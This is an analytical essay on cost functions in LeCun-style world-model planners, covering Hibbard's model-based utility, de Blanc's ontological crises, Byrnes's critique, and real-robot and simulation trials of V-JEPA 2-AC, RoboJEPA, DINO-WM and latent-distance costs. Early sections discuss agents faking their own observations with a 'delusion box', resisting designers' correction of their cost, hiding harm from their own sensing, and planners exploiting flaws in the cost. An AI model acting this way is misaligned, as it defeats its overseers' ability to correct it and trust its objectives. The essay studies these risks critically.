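A decade before LeCun's paper, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed defining an agent's objective on its learned model to prevent self-delusion. Hibbard uses utility, which an agent maximises, where LeCun uses cost. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. They argued that a reinforcement learner would use it, because a faked reward of 1 at every step is higher than an honest average below 1. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would use it too.

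Hibbard's agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the inferred model, $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and $u_q$ is the utility of that possibility. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he sees.

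In one of his examples, the agent observes a value, true or false, that the environment redraws at random every fourth step. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matched the value, and it can switch on a delusion box that overwrites its observations. With the box off, it knows the value on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. With the box on, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. It leaves the box off because faked observations make its predictions worse without raising its utility.

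A cost computed on states has this advantage, but computing a cost on embeddings isn't enough to get it. If the gripper could hold a photograph of itself at the cup in front of the camera, the encoder would map this view close to the goal embedding. A predictor trained on recordings of such tricks would predict that embedding, so a plan to do this would get a low goal-image energy. The embedding describes what the camera shows, so this cost resembles the observation-based goals that Orseau and Ring warned about. Hibbard's protection requires a state that distinguishes the cup from a picture of the cup, which usually takes memory of the agent's earlier actions. LeCun allows the perception module to combine its estimate with remembered information, so his full design could make this distinction.

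Hibbard's result has limits, most of which he states himself. He shows it for two small examples and gives no general proof. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe, so it has no incentive to keep its sensors accurate. He also proves that an agent that judges possible changes by its present utility function will not rewrite that function, provided that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. This helps LeCun, who wants an immutable cost, but an agent that prefers to keep its utility function also has a reason to stop its designers from correcting the cost, as Byrnes's argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

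A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a subtler form of tampering. An agent whose cost function penalizes harm could arrange for the harm to happen out of its sight, with no report reaching it. This does not lower the expected cost if the model still predicts the harm. But if the agent neither perceives nor predicts the harm, the harm adds nothing to the cost, even if the designers have fixed the cost function.

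### Translating an objective into a new model

In Hibbard's approach, designers cannot define utility directly in terms of the agent's model, because the agent has not learned it yet. They instead write specifications, such as a name, a description and pictures of a person whose health matters, and an algorithm matches these to structures in the learned model. Hibbard does not define the matching algorithm, and he warns that a specification may match nothing and that the match may change as learning continues.

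More data does not remove this difficulty. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), shows for a restricted class of finite models that, given long enough histories, the most probable model behaves very much like the true one but need not be identical to it. For example, the encoder with exchanged axes predicts as well as the original but has different internal states, so a cost written for one can be wrong for the other.

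Peter de Blanc named the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the set of states and things that an agent's model contains. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined on the old one may no longer mean anything. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model. De Blanc rejects defining the goal on observations instead, because they are only a proxy for what designers care about and the agent may manipulate them.

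He proposes translating the goal using a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones and a second map back, chosen together so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The utility of a new state is then the old utility of the states it maps to.

In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four rooms, then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs mapped the new right end to the old one, so the goal carried over as hoped. It mapped the new middle room to each of the two old middle rooms with a probability of about one half.

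That split matters if the agent's goal was instead to stand in the second room from the left. With four rooms, that room is next to the left end and two steps from the right end. With five, the second room is still next to the left end, but the third is the one two steps from the right end. De Blanc's map gives the second room a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. Neither model contains information about whether the designers meant the room next to the left end or the room two steps from the right end.

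De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite set of states and the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical for large models. An engineer with two encoders has an easier task in one respect, because she can run both on the same images and train a network to convert new embeddings into old ones. In the two-number example, this network would swap the axes back and restore the heat term. The hard-wired function would then receive its input through a trained component, which an inspector would have to test after every update.

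### LeCun's defence

LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly, and no reply from him appears under the post, although Byrnes invited him to work on the problem and offered to talk. LeCun's public statements on safety do respond to much of the criticism.

LeCun's main argument is that safety comes from engineering over time. In an interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he rejected the idea that someone will switch on a superintelligent system, get it slightly wrong and lose control. Nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet, and airliners became safe through decades of careful work. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he has also said that asking how to make human-level AI safe today is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he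 expects guardrails, careful engineering and regulation to reduce the risk to about that of air travel.

This argument is stronger for the cost module than Byrnes's post allows. Designers can keep the cost fixed within one version of an agent and revise it for the next, so immutability need not prevent correction. They can also test parts separately, a feature of the design that Byrnes values. In the comments, he wrote that the world model and the critic may each be an unreadable mass of numbers, but that knowing where each one is, what it does and how it learns still matters. Another commenter doubted that these labels would hold, since the critic and the actor may develop partial world models of their own. A reader quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compared the work with making self-driving cars safe, where engineers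 can debug the components one by one but need massive and continuing tests of how they interact with varied surroundings.

LeCun's other argument is an analogy with animals, whose innate drives guide their behaviour without anyone programming each action. Crest Africa reports that when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said AI needs something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own objective-driven design. LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as essential, along with simpler rules such as not running people over.

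Byrnes accepts part of this, because humans are sometimes kind, so some set of innate drives can probably produce kindness in a brain-like system. He guesses that the human version would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. But nobody knows what those lines are, and they may work only in a creature with a human body that grows up among people. Fixed drives also seem able to coexist with a changing model of the world in animals, since a burn still hurts a child whose concepts have changed a great deal. This example is less helpful for a drive that responds to other people's joy, which, unlike pain, does not start from dedicated receptors.

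During a 2023 dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity, LeCun wrote that systems which want to dominate would have to be "specifically designed to do so". Byrnes's battery argument directly challenges this, because its agent has no drive to dominate and seeks control only as a means to an end. A guardrail requiring submission to humans would block the agent's plan if somebody could write one. The rule against running people over is easier to write, because engineers can define a collision, simulate millions of them and measure how often the agent causes one. They have no such test for submission, and a planner would search for gaps in whatever definition they used.

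The comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because a planner that minimises cost tends to find flaws in the function that measures it, and nothing in a jet engine does this to a safety inspection. Byrnes adds that engineers cannot simply patch such a flaw once they have reproduced it, because making networks robust against inputs chosen to fool them is an unsolved problem.

LeCun has also told the physicist Max Tegmark that the worst outcome is a failure to make such systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them". This assumes that tests would reveal the danger in time and that every developer would stop. Byrnes thinks researchers should not rely on that assumption when deciding what to work on first. He compares LeCun's programme to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that leaves its attitude to humans for later, and he would halt the rest of the research until someone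 has solved that problem.

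## Robot trials with goal images

The planners tested on real robot arms are far simpler than the agent Byrnes worries about. They have no drives, and their only objective is to make the camera's view resemble a goal image. The trials show how well this objective works when predictions are imperfect, and how much of each task people still specify by hand.

The best-documented case is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in June 2025. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training, planner and trials in two laboratories.

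### Learning from video first and robots second

Meta trained the encoder, which has about one billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, and a million still images. The encoder receives a clip with patches removed, and a second network predicts the embeddings of the missing patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target embeddings, which prevents representational collapse. This stage includes no robot actions, so the model can learn how objects usually move but not what a motor command does.

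The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on top of it. Their data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a Franka arm, a common research robot, at a table. They used only clips of at least four seconds, less than 62 hours in total. The recordings include failures, and the training used no rewards, task descriptions or success labels.

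Each clip contributes 16 frames. For every frame, the recording also gives the state of the arm's gripper as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next.

The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers per patch. That makes 360,448 numbers per frame, compared with 192 in the small model of Maes and colleagues. The researchers froze the encoder, so a given frame produces the same numbers throughout the predictor's training.

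Two losses train the predictor. For the first, called teacher forcing, the predictor receives the true embeddings, gripper states and actions up to frame $k$ and predicts the embedding of frame $k+1$:

$$L_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \|\hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\|_1.$$

For the second, the rollout loss, the predictor takes its own first output as the input for its next step, and training compares the result with the true embedding two steps ahead:

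$$L_{\text{rollout}} = \|P(a_{1:2};\, s_1, z_1) - z_3\|_1.$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $a$ an action and $s$ the gripper state. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. With teacher forcing alone, the predictor would never train on its own imperfect predictions, which it must use as inputs whenever a plan has more than one step.

### The energy and the search

With $z_k$ as the embedding of the current image and $z_g$ as that of the goal photograph, the energy of a plan is

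$$E(a_{1:T}) = \|P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1.$$

The subscript 1 marks the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two arrays. One number that is off by 4 adds 4 to the energy, and four numbers that are each off by 1 also add 4 in total. With squared differences, the first case would add 16 and the second 4.

The sum gives every patch of the image equal weight. Suppose the arm covers 40 of the 256 patches and a cup covers 8. If both are in the wrong place and the numbers for their patches are off by the same amount on average, the arm contributes five times as much energy as the cup. This is only a rough guide, since the encoder mixes information between patches. A difference that no action can affect, such as a change in the light, adds about the same amount of energy to every candidate, so it has little effect on their ranking.

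The planner searches with CEM. In each of 10 rounds it samples 800 candidate actions and refits its distribution to the best 10. It plans only one action ahead, so choosing one movement takes 8,000 predictions, which take 16 seconds on a single graphics card. It replans after every movement. Assran and colleagues found that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

The planner can move the gripper by at most about 13 cm per action. The paper describes the limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, but that would allow only 7.5 cm. A limit of 7.5 cm along each of the three axes fits the 13 cm figure, since √3 × 7.5 ≈ 13. The researchers imposed the cap because large actions are rare in the training data and the predictor is less trustworthy there. The cap therefore keeps the search out of one region where a plan could look good only because of a prediction error. Because it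 is a constraint, no reduction in energy can outweigh it, whereas the terms in LeCun's 2022 weighted sum can be traded off against one another. But the cap limits only the length of each movement and does not prevent the arm from hitting things along the way.

### A plot of the energy

Assran and colleagues also plotted the energy for one reaching task, varying the two horizontal components of a single action and keeping the vertical movement at zero. The surface is fairly smooth and bowl-shaped near its minimum, which makes the search easier. The minimum was at about (0, −0.05), while the action that would have reached the goal was (0, −0.1).

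The researchers conclude that the model infers the effect of actions reasonably well. The movement it preferred was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been (5 cm instead of 10 cm, if the units are metres). This does little harm when the arm is moving through empty space, because the planner replans after every movement.

Anyone with the model can draw such a plot, but it is limited as an audit. It covers a two-dimensional slice of one task without contact, whereas the difficult cases involve gripping an object. It also shows the combined effect of the predictor and the distance, so a reader cannot tell whether the predictor overestimated the movement or the distance between embeddings was misleading.

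### Trials in two laboratories

The researchers ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. They used the same weights in both, with a single uncalibrated colour camera, and collected no training data there. In the three reaching tasks they plotted, the gripper had to match the position shown in a photograph. It came within 4 cm of the goal in all three, and the distance fell with every step.

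V-JEPA 2 compares V-JEPA 2-AC with two other systems, including Octo, which learned to copy recorded robot actions and can take a goal image as its instruction. Octo learned from more than a million robot recordings before being fine-tuned on all of Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from about 23,000 recordings. Octo maps images directly to actions, so it has no energy to plot.

Cosmos is a video generator with seven billion parameters, trained on 20 million hours of video. The researchers fine-tuned it on Droid to predict the results of actions, then planned with it using CEM and the distance to the encoded goal image. They had to adjust the training in several ways because the model at first struggled to use the information in the starting frame. They believed this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

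Each system had ten trials per task in a laboratory, with different object locations and starting poses. The table gives the number of successes. The researchers tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory, so V-JEPA 2-AC's results there appear separately.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs (of 20) | Octo, both labs (of 20) | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 (of 10) | Cosmos, lab 2 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
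| Reach | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 | 7 | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 16 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

V-JEPA 2-AC clearly did better than Octo at grasping the cup and at both pick-and-place tasks. The two performed equally or nearly equally at reaching and at moving while holding a box. With so few trials, a result of 13 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 43% to 82%.

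Every system's performance depended on the object. The easiest way to grasp the cup is to grip the rim with one finger inside, so a slightly inaccurate movement misses. The box can be gripped in many ways, but the fingers must open wide enough to fit around it. A photograph of a finished grasp does not show that the gripper has to open first, and a planner that looks only one action ahead can easily miss this step.

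V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials with the box, but in only 5 of 20 trials where it just had to grasp the box. Placing the box requires grasping it first, so the two tasks must have differed in some way that made the longer one easier. The starting positions may have differed, or the extra goal images in the pick-and-place task may have helped.

Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, so each of V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions was about 150 times faster. Cosmos might have done better with more samples, but a full pick-and-place run already took it over an hour.

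### Subgoal images

The planner received one goal photograph for reaching, grasping and moving with an object, and three for pick-and-place. The first of the three showed the gripper holding the object, the second the object near its destination, and the third the object in place. The planner worked towards the first photograph for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

A simplified example shows why one photograph would not have been enough. Suppose the table is a line with the cup at 0 and the gripper at 4, and the goal photograph shows both at 10. Each action moves the gripper by 1, and the energy is the sum of the gripper's and the cup's distances from 10, which starts at 6 + 10 = 16. A step towards the cup raises the energy to 17, while a step towards the destination lowers it to 15, so a planner that looks one action ahead moves away from the cup. It ends up at 10 with an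 empty gripper and an energy of 10, and any further step would raise the energy.

Fetching the cup first would eventually lower the energy to 0, but only after raising it to 20. The planner would have to look ten actions ahead for this detour to score better than going straight to the destination. If the first photograph instead shows the gripper at the cup, the energy starts at 4 and falls with each step toward the cup.

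The subgoals therefore specify that the robot must take hold of an object before moving it, which the energy does not capture. Because they are photographs, they are much easier to audit than the inferred subgoals in LeCun's hierarchical design. But a person has to break every new task into subgoals in advance.

The rule for switching between goal images is also part of the objective. The paper's main description gives only step counts, so the planner would turn to the second image after four steps even if the gripper had missed the object. One of the paper's figure captions instead links the switch to achieving the subgoal. The two rules give the same result unless something goes wrong, such as a failed grasp, so an auditor would need to know which one the software uses.

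### Limits that the researchers reported

The first limit is that the model has to infer from the image which way is forward. An action such as "5 cm forward" is defined relative to the robot's base, which is often outside the camera's view, and the model isn't given the camera's position. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well, and kept it for all their experiments.

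To measure the effect, they placed the camera at different angles around the table, between roughly 35 and 85 degrees from the robot's base, and recorded 201 steps of random horizontal movement at each. For every pair of neighbouring frames, they computed the action that minimised the energy and compared it with the action the arm took. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation, which grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle.

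If the model's idea of forward is off by 30 degrees, a planned movement of 10 cm takes the gripper 8.7 cm forward and 5 cm sideways. The formula, weights and task would be the same as in a successful run, and only the camera position would differ. An audit of the energy would therefore be valid only for camera positions like those in the tests. Because the error is regular, the robot could measure it by making random movements and then correct its actions, but the researchers did not do this in their trials.

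The second limit is the planning horizon. As plans get longer, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues say that pick-and-place without subgoal images requires planning further ahead.

The third limit is that the planner accepts only images as goals. A person who wants a cup moved must first produce a picture of the cup in its new place. The researchers expect that stating the goal in words would often be more natural outside the laboratory.

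Like Maes and colleagues, they trained a network to turn predicted embeddings into pictures. For the same arm movements, the pictures showed the cup moving with a closed gripper and staying in place with an open one. In another sequence, the predicted cup ended up slightly lower than the real one. Such pictures help a person find large errors in a prediction, but the planner does not use them.

### One photograph and a larger predictor

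In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, a Meta team that included several of the same researchers, tested whether a larger predictor could work without subgoals. They trained predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 sets of recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They used the newer V-JEPA 2.1 as the frozen encoder because they had found early on that performance improved predictably with predictor size on this encoder but not on V-JEPA 2.

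On a real Franka arm, their planner looked five steps ahead, sampled 4,096 candidates per round and carried out two actions before planning again. It controlled the gripper's position and opening but kept its orientation fixed. The researchers made its single goal photograph by running a set motion and placing the object by hand. The arm's pose in the photograph matched its starting pose, so only the object's position differed. This is like starting the gripper at 10 in the line example, where every possible first step raises the energy.

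For comparison, the trials also included π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. The table shows success rates for these two models and four of the eight predictors.

| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
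| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Larger predictors were much better at grasping and lifting. Models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. The trend was weaker for pick-and-place. The 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest one, and the 1-billion-parameter model had a 10% success rate, lower than the smallest model's.

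The researchers report 30 episodes per task for each RoboJEPA model. A success rate of 2% or 8% (the 50-million model's score on lifting) is impossible with 30 episodes, so the number of lifting trials is uncertain. They call the π models reference points, not direct competitors, because these models take different instructions, had further training on Droid and control the arm differently. They suggest that π₀.₅ failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the Droid instructions.

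All eight RoboJEPA planners used the same encoder, energy formula, kind of goal photograph and search settings, but one grasped the object in 30% of trials and another in 67%. The difference comes from the predictor, so an audit of the objective has to include the predictor as well as the energy formula.

Zholus and colleagues propose an easier test than robot trials. They measure how far the predicted embeddings are from the true ones on held-out recordings, and report that this error is a reliable proxy for performance on the robot. Their grasping results support this more clearly than their pick-and-place results. Terver and colleagues had already found, with smaller models, that accurate predictions do not guarantee successful planning.

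RoboJEPA's best success rate for pick-and-place is 31%, far below the 65% to 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC reached with three photographs. The trials differed in objects, rooms and robot settings, so the gap doesn't measure the value of subgoals exactly. RoboJEPA's rule for success was also lenient in counting an object that reached the target even if the robot had dropped it on the way. Still, the comparison suggests that extra photographs help more than a much larger model on tasks where the robot must first move away from the goal.

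### Results from other groups

In *BridgeV2W*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who work outside Meta, tested goal images on a real arm using an adapted video generator, which predicts images instead of embeddings. They convert each planned action into a silhouette of the robot as the camera would see it, and the generator fills in the rest of the scene. Because the silhouette depends on the camera's position, the model does not have to infer which direction is forward. This addresses the weakness that Assran and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2-AC, but it requires a calibrated camera during planning.

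Chen and colleagues plan with CEM and two goal photographs, one of the grasp and one of the final state. Over four tasks with a Franka arm, their planner succeeded in 18 of 40 trials, compared with 17 of 40 for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that follows written instructions. A difference of one trial is too small to show that either is better. The planner placed a bottle on a plate, put a toy on a shelf and closed a drawer in 5 of 10 trials each, and flipped a cup in 3 of 10. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the drawer and cup tasks to the need to search over rotations, and report that using more samples for rotation helped.

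They also used the generator to estimate how well other robot models would perform, and found that it sometimes predicted more successes than the real arm achieved. The generator was trained mostly on successful demonstrations, so it tends to show a success even when the actions are slightly wrong. The same bias would be a problem for any planner, because it would give a slightly wrong plan the low energy of a successful one. Droid's mixture of successes and failures should make V-JEPA 2-AC less prone to this bias, though the trials did not test that.

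No independent group appears to have published a replication of the V-JEPA 2-AC trials on real arms, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tests the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor with a Franka arm, but in a simulator. Its baseline planners receive an extra bias at longer range and rely on the visual goal alone only at 30 cm or closer, which suggests that the distance to a goal image gives weak guidance from far away.

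### What these planners lack

None of these systems has LeCun's intrinsic cost. Their energy has no terms for force, heat, power consumption or collisions, and such terms would be hard to add without new data. The gripper state that V-JEPA 2-AC uses contains position, orientation and opening but not force, so its predictor has not learned to predict hard impacts. A plan that crushes a paper cup has a high energy only if the crushed cup looks different from the one in the goal image.

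These systems also have no critic. In the line example, a critic trained on past attempts could learn that an empty gripper at the destination rarely leads to success and assign that state a higher cost. Researchers compensate with subgoal images or a longer horizon. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside the world model to provide the starting point for the search, one of the uses LeCun proposes for a policy.

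People do the configurator's work here too, choosing the photographs, their order and the number of steps for each. RoboJEPA's predictor receives images from a side camera and a wrist camera, but in the real-arm trials the researchers gave the wrist camera zero weight in the energy, so only the side view counts towards the goal. An auditor could read these choices in a settings file, which is impossible with a trained configurator whose weights change during a task.

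As in the model of Maes and colleagues, the energy applies only to the last predicted state. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner therefore scores the end of each movement but not the path to it, and RoboJEPA's planner predicts five steps ahead but uses only the energy of the fifth.

The main limit that applies regardless of the goal image is a cap on the size of each movement, which is part of the search, not the cost. Zholus and colleagues attribute their cap to the robot's speed limits. They describe it as 5 cm per step on the real arm but list it as 0.15, presumably in metres, in their settings, so the value would need checking against the code.

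## Simulation studies of what latent distance measures

Trials on real robot arms rarely show whether the predictor or the latent distance caused a failure. In a simulator, researchers can test the distance by itself, and the results differ greatly between encoders even when the cost formula is the same.

### One formula with different encoders

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described an early planner of this kind. Its frozen encoder, DINOv2, was pretrained on a large collection of still images and outputs a vector for each image patch. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on recorded behaviour without rewards, then used CEM to find actions that minimised the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image.

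The researchers tested the model in six simulated environments, four of which have a clear criterion for success. In Maze and Wall an agent has to navigate to a position, in Reach a robot arm has to take up a given pose, and the fourth is Push-T. The other two environments involve rope and loose particles. To see how much the results depended on the encoder, they also trained predictors on three encoders that compress the whole image into a single array. The table gives success rates over 50 random pairs of start and goal.

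| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, one array per image | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, one array per image | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DINO, one array per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINOv2, one array per patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

Zhou and colleagues think that the single arrays lose spatial detail, but another of their measurements suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They scored how closely pictures decoded from the predicted embeddings resembled the true frames, with lower scores for closer matches. In Wall, the ResNet model scored 0.002, almost as good as the patch model's 0.0016 and better than the other two single-array models, yet its planner had the lowest success rate, 12%. The picture score may be a weak test here because most of a Wall image never changes, but this result is still a reason not to judge a cost by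 whether its predictions look right.

Terver and colleagues later compared encoders on a wider set of tasks: Maze, Wall, Push-T, two reaching tasks from the robot simulator Metaworld, two tasks in the simulated kitchen Robocasa, and recordings of a real Franka arm. The Franka score depends on how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones. DINO encoders did better than V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 encoders of the same size, which the researchers attribute to DINO's sharper separation of objects. The ranking has since changed, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2.1 as the most consistent encoder in its tests. In those tests, the range over which planning worked varied from five to ten steps depending on the frozen encoder, with the planner and the type of predictor kept the same.

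Success rates also depend on how researchers measure them. For DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues reported 96% on Wall and 90% on Push-T, while Terver and colleagues measured 64% and 66%. Terver's group used different planner settings and averaged over three training runs and the last ten rounds of training, with 96 episodes each time.

### How a distance adds up differences

A goal-image energy weights all patches equally, so it can favour the wrong plan. Suppose the encoder divides the image into 256 patches and the operator wants a cup moved. Plan A brings the arm to the exact pose in the goal photograph but leaves the cup in the wrong place, so every number in 4 patches is off by 1.0. Plan B puts the cup in the right place but leaves the arm slightly out of position, so every number in 30 patches is off by 0.2.

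| Plan | Average absolute difference | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: arm right, cup wrong | 4 × 1.0 / 256 = 0.016 | 4 × 1.0² / 256 = 0.016 |
| B: cup right, arm slightly wrong | 30 × 0.2 / 256 = 0.023 | 30 × 0.2² / 256 = 0.005 |

With absolute differences, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, the planner chooses A and matches the arm first. With squared differences, it chooses B because squaring shrinks small errors. Once the arm's error exceeds about 0.37 per number, B again has higher energy than A.

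Terver and colleagues report that the squared distance always did better than the absolute one, but their results include a few exceptions, such as DINO-WM on the real-arm recordings (39.4 for squared, 41.7 for absolute). The difference is large mainly on Wall, where their best model succeeded in 79% of trials with the squared distance and 47% with the absolute one. On Push-T the success rates were 70% and 63%, and on the kitchen task of placing an object there was almost no difference. Wall has no arm that could dominate the image, so the effect in the patch example can't explain the gap there.

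Adding the robot's own measured position to the state and to the cost, with a weight of 0.1, helped consistently. Without it, most failures on Metaworld came from the arm reaching the goal quickly and then oscillating around it. Someone has to choose this weight, as with the weights in LeCun's cost module. In the patch example, the extra term would count against plan B because it measures the arm's position, not the cup's.

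Embedding size also affects latent distance. Along the same recorded Metaworld episode, the relative change in distance to the goal was about ten times smaller with a large encoder than with a small one. Terver and colleagues think this makes nearby states harder for the planner to distinguish. Larger encoders helped on the real-arm recordings but not in the simulated environments.

Other choices affected the predictor more than the choice of distance did. Predictors that saw two frames at a time, enough to infer velocity, did much better than those that saw one. Training on the predictor's own outputs helped up to two steps ahead in simulation and up to six on the real-arm recordings. The researchers fixed the planning horizon for each task, so their study does not show how success changes with the horizon.

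They also looked for a substitute for planning trials that takes less compute, by comparing success rates with prediction error throughout training. The rank correlation between low error and high success averaged 0.86 on Push-T and 0.47 on Metaworld. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the cases in the same order, and 0 means no relation. One reason they give for the weak link is that minimising the distance between the last imagined state and the goal is only a heuristic.

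### Where the distance stops rising

LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, allows a more direct test of that heuristic. It has about 18 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from scratch, so its embedding space doesn't depend on a large image collection. It also plans quickly. In one comparison, DINO-WM took about 75 times as long. For *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, independent researcher Joyjeet Singh trained a copy of the model on Two-Room, where a door in the dividing wall connects the rooms. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps ahead in the recordings but only 26% of those 100 steps ahead.

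Singh first checked the predictor by running it forward under recorded actions and comparing its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps its error was still only 19% of that baseline, and the planner uses predictions at most 25 steps ahead.

He then tested the cost without planning. He rendered recorded positions as images, encoded them, and compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs.

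| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

The correlation over all pairs was 0.426. Latent distance rises steeply at first, and pairs less than 20 units apart already have 77% of the highest average in the table. It flattens at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost the same cost for every plan, and a plan that leads away from the goal can get a slightly lower cost than one that leads towards it.

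The failures fit this pattern. The planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed trials with far goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

Singh does not explain why the distance flattens, but the penalty against collapse may be part of the reason. It pushes the 192 numbers in an embedding towards independent normal distributions with a variance of 1. If it succeeded completely, two unrelated embeddings would typically be √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart, wherever the agent stood in the two images, which is close to the plateau at about 20. The penalty cannot be the full explanation, because the latent distance rose over the whole range in two other versions of the model, presumably trained with the same penalty.

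Those two versions were also the better planners. Across four sets of weights, including the ones that Maes and colleagues released, success on far goals followed the same order as the rank correlation between latent and true distance:

| Weights | Rank correlation | Success on far goals | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, run 2 | 0.872 | 80% | 0.829 |
| Singh, run 0 | 0.846 | 66% | not given |
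| Singh, main version | 0.445 | 26% | 0.116 |
| Maes and colleagues | 0.423 | 14% | 0.410 |

The three error figures Singh lists show that the most accurate predictor can be a poor planner. They do not support his claim that planning success falls as prediction accuracy rises, since the worst planner has the middle error. The two versions with a usable distance also received fewer past frames and used a different action format, and he could not separate these causes.

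### Replacing only the cost

The embedding already contained the agent's position. Singh fitted a linear probe on 350 images, predicting each coordinate as a weighted sum of the embedding's 192 numbers. On another 150 images, the probe located the agent to within 1.7 units on average and explained 99% of the variation in position. He then tried two other cost functions, keeping the encoder, predictor and search unchanged.

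The first is the distance between the positions decoded from the predicted state and the goal. The second uses a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames from the same recording, without being given any positions. The table shows success on far goals, with 50 trials per entry.

| Cost | Singh's main version | Weights of Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
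| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

Such large gains without retraining the world model are strong evidence that the cost was the main obstacle in this environment. The learned cost also reached 92% of far goals in a third of the usual number of steps, compared with 20% for the latent distance.

On the original weights, the learned cost was much worse than the linear one. Singh had trained it on embeddings of real images, but the planner applies it to embeddings produced by the predictor. Switching from real to predicted embeddings raised the learned cost's average error by only 3% with his own predictor, from 12.5 to 12.9 steps, but by 74% with the predictor of Maes and colleagues, from 10.4 to 18.0. He then retrained the cost on predicted embeddings as well, which cut the 74% increase to 11%. The 34% in the table is the result after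 this retraining.

Singh would not have found the problem on his own weights, where the two kinds of embedding nearly coincide, and a test on real images alone would have missed it on the other weights. An auditor therefore has to test the cost on the predicted states that the planner will score.

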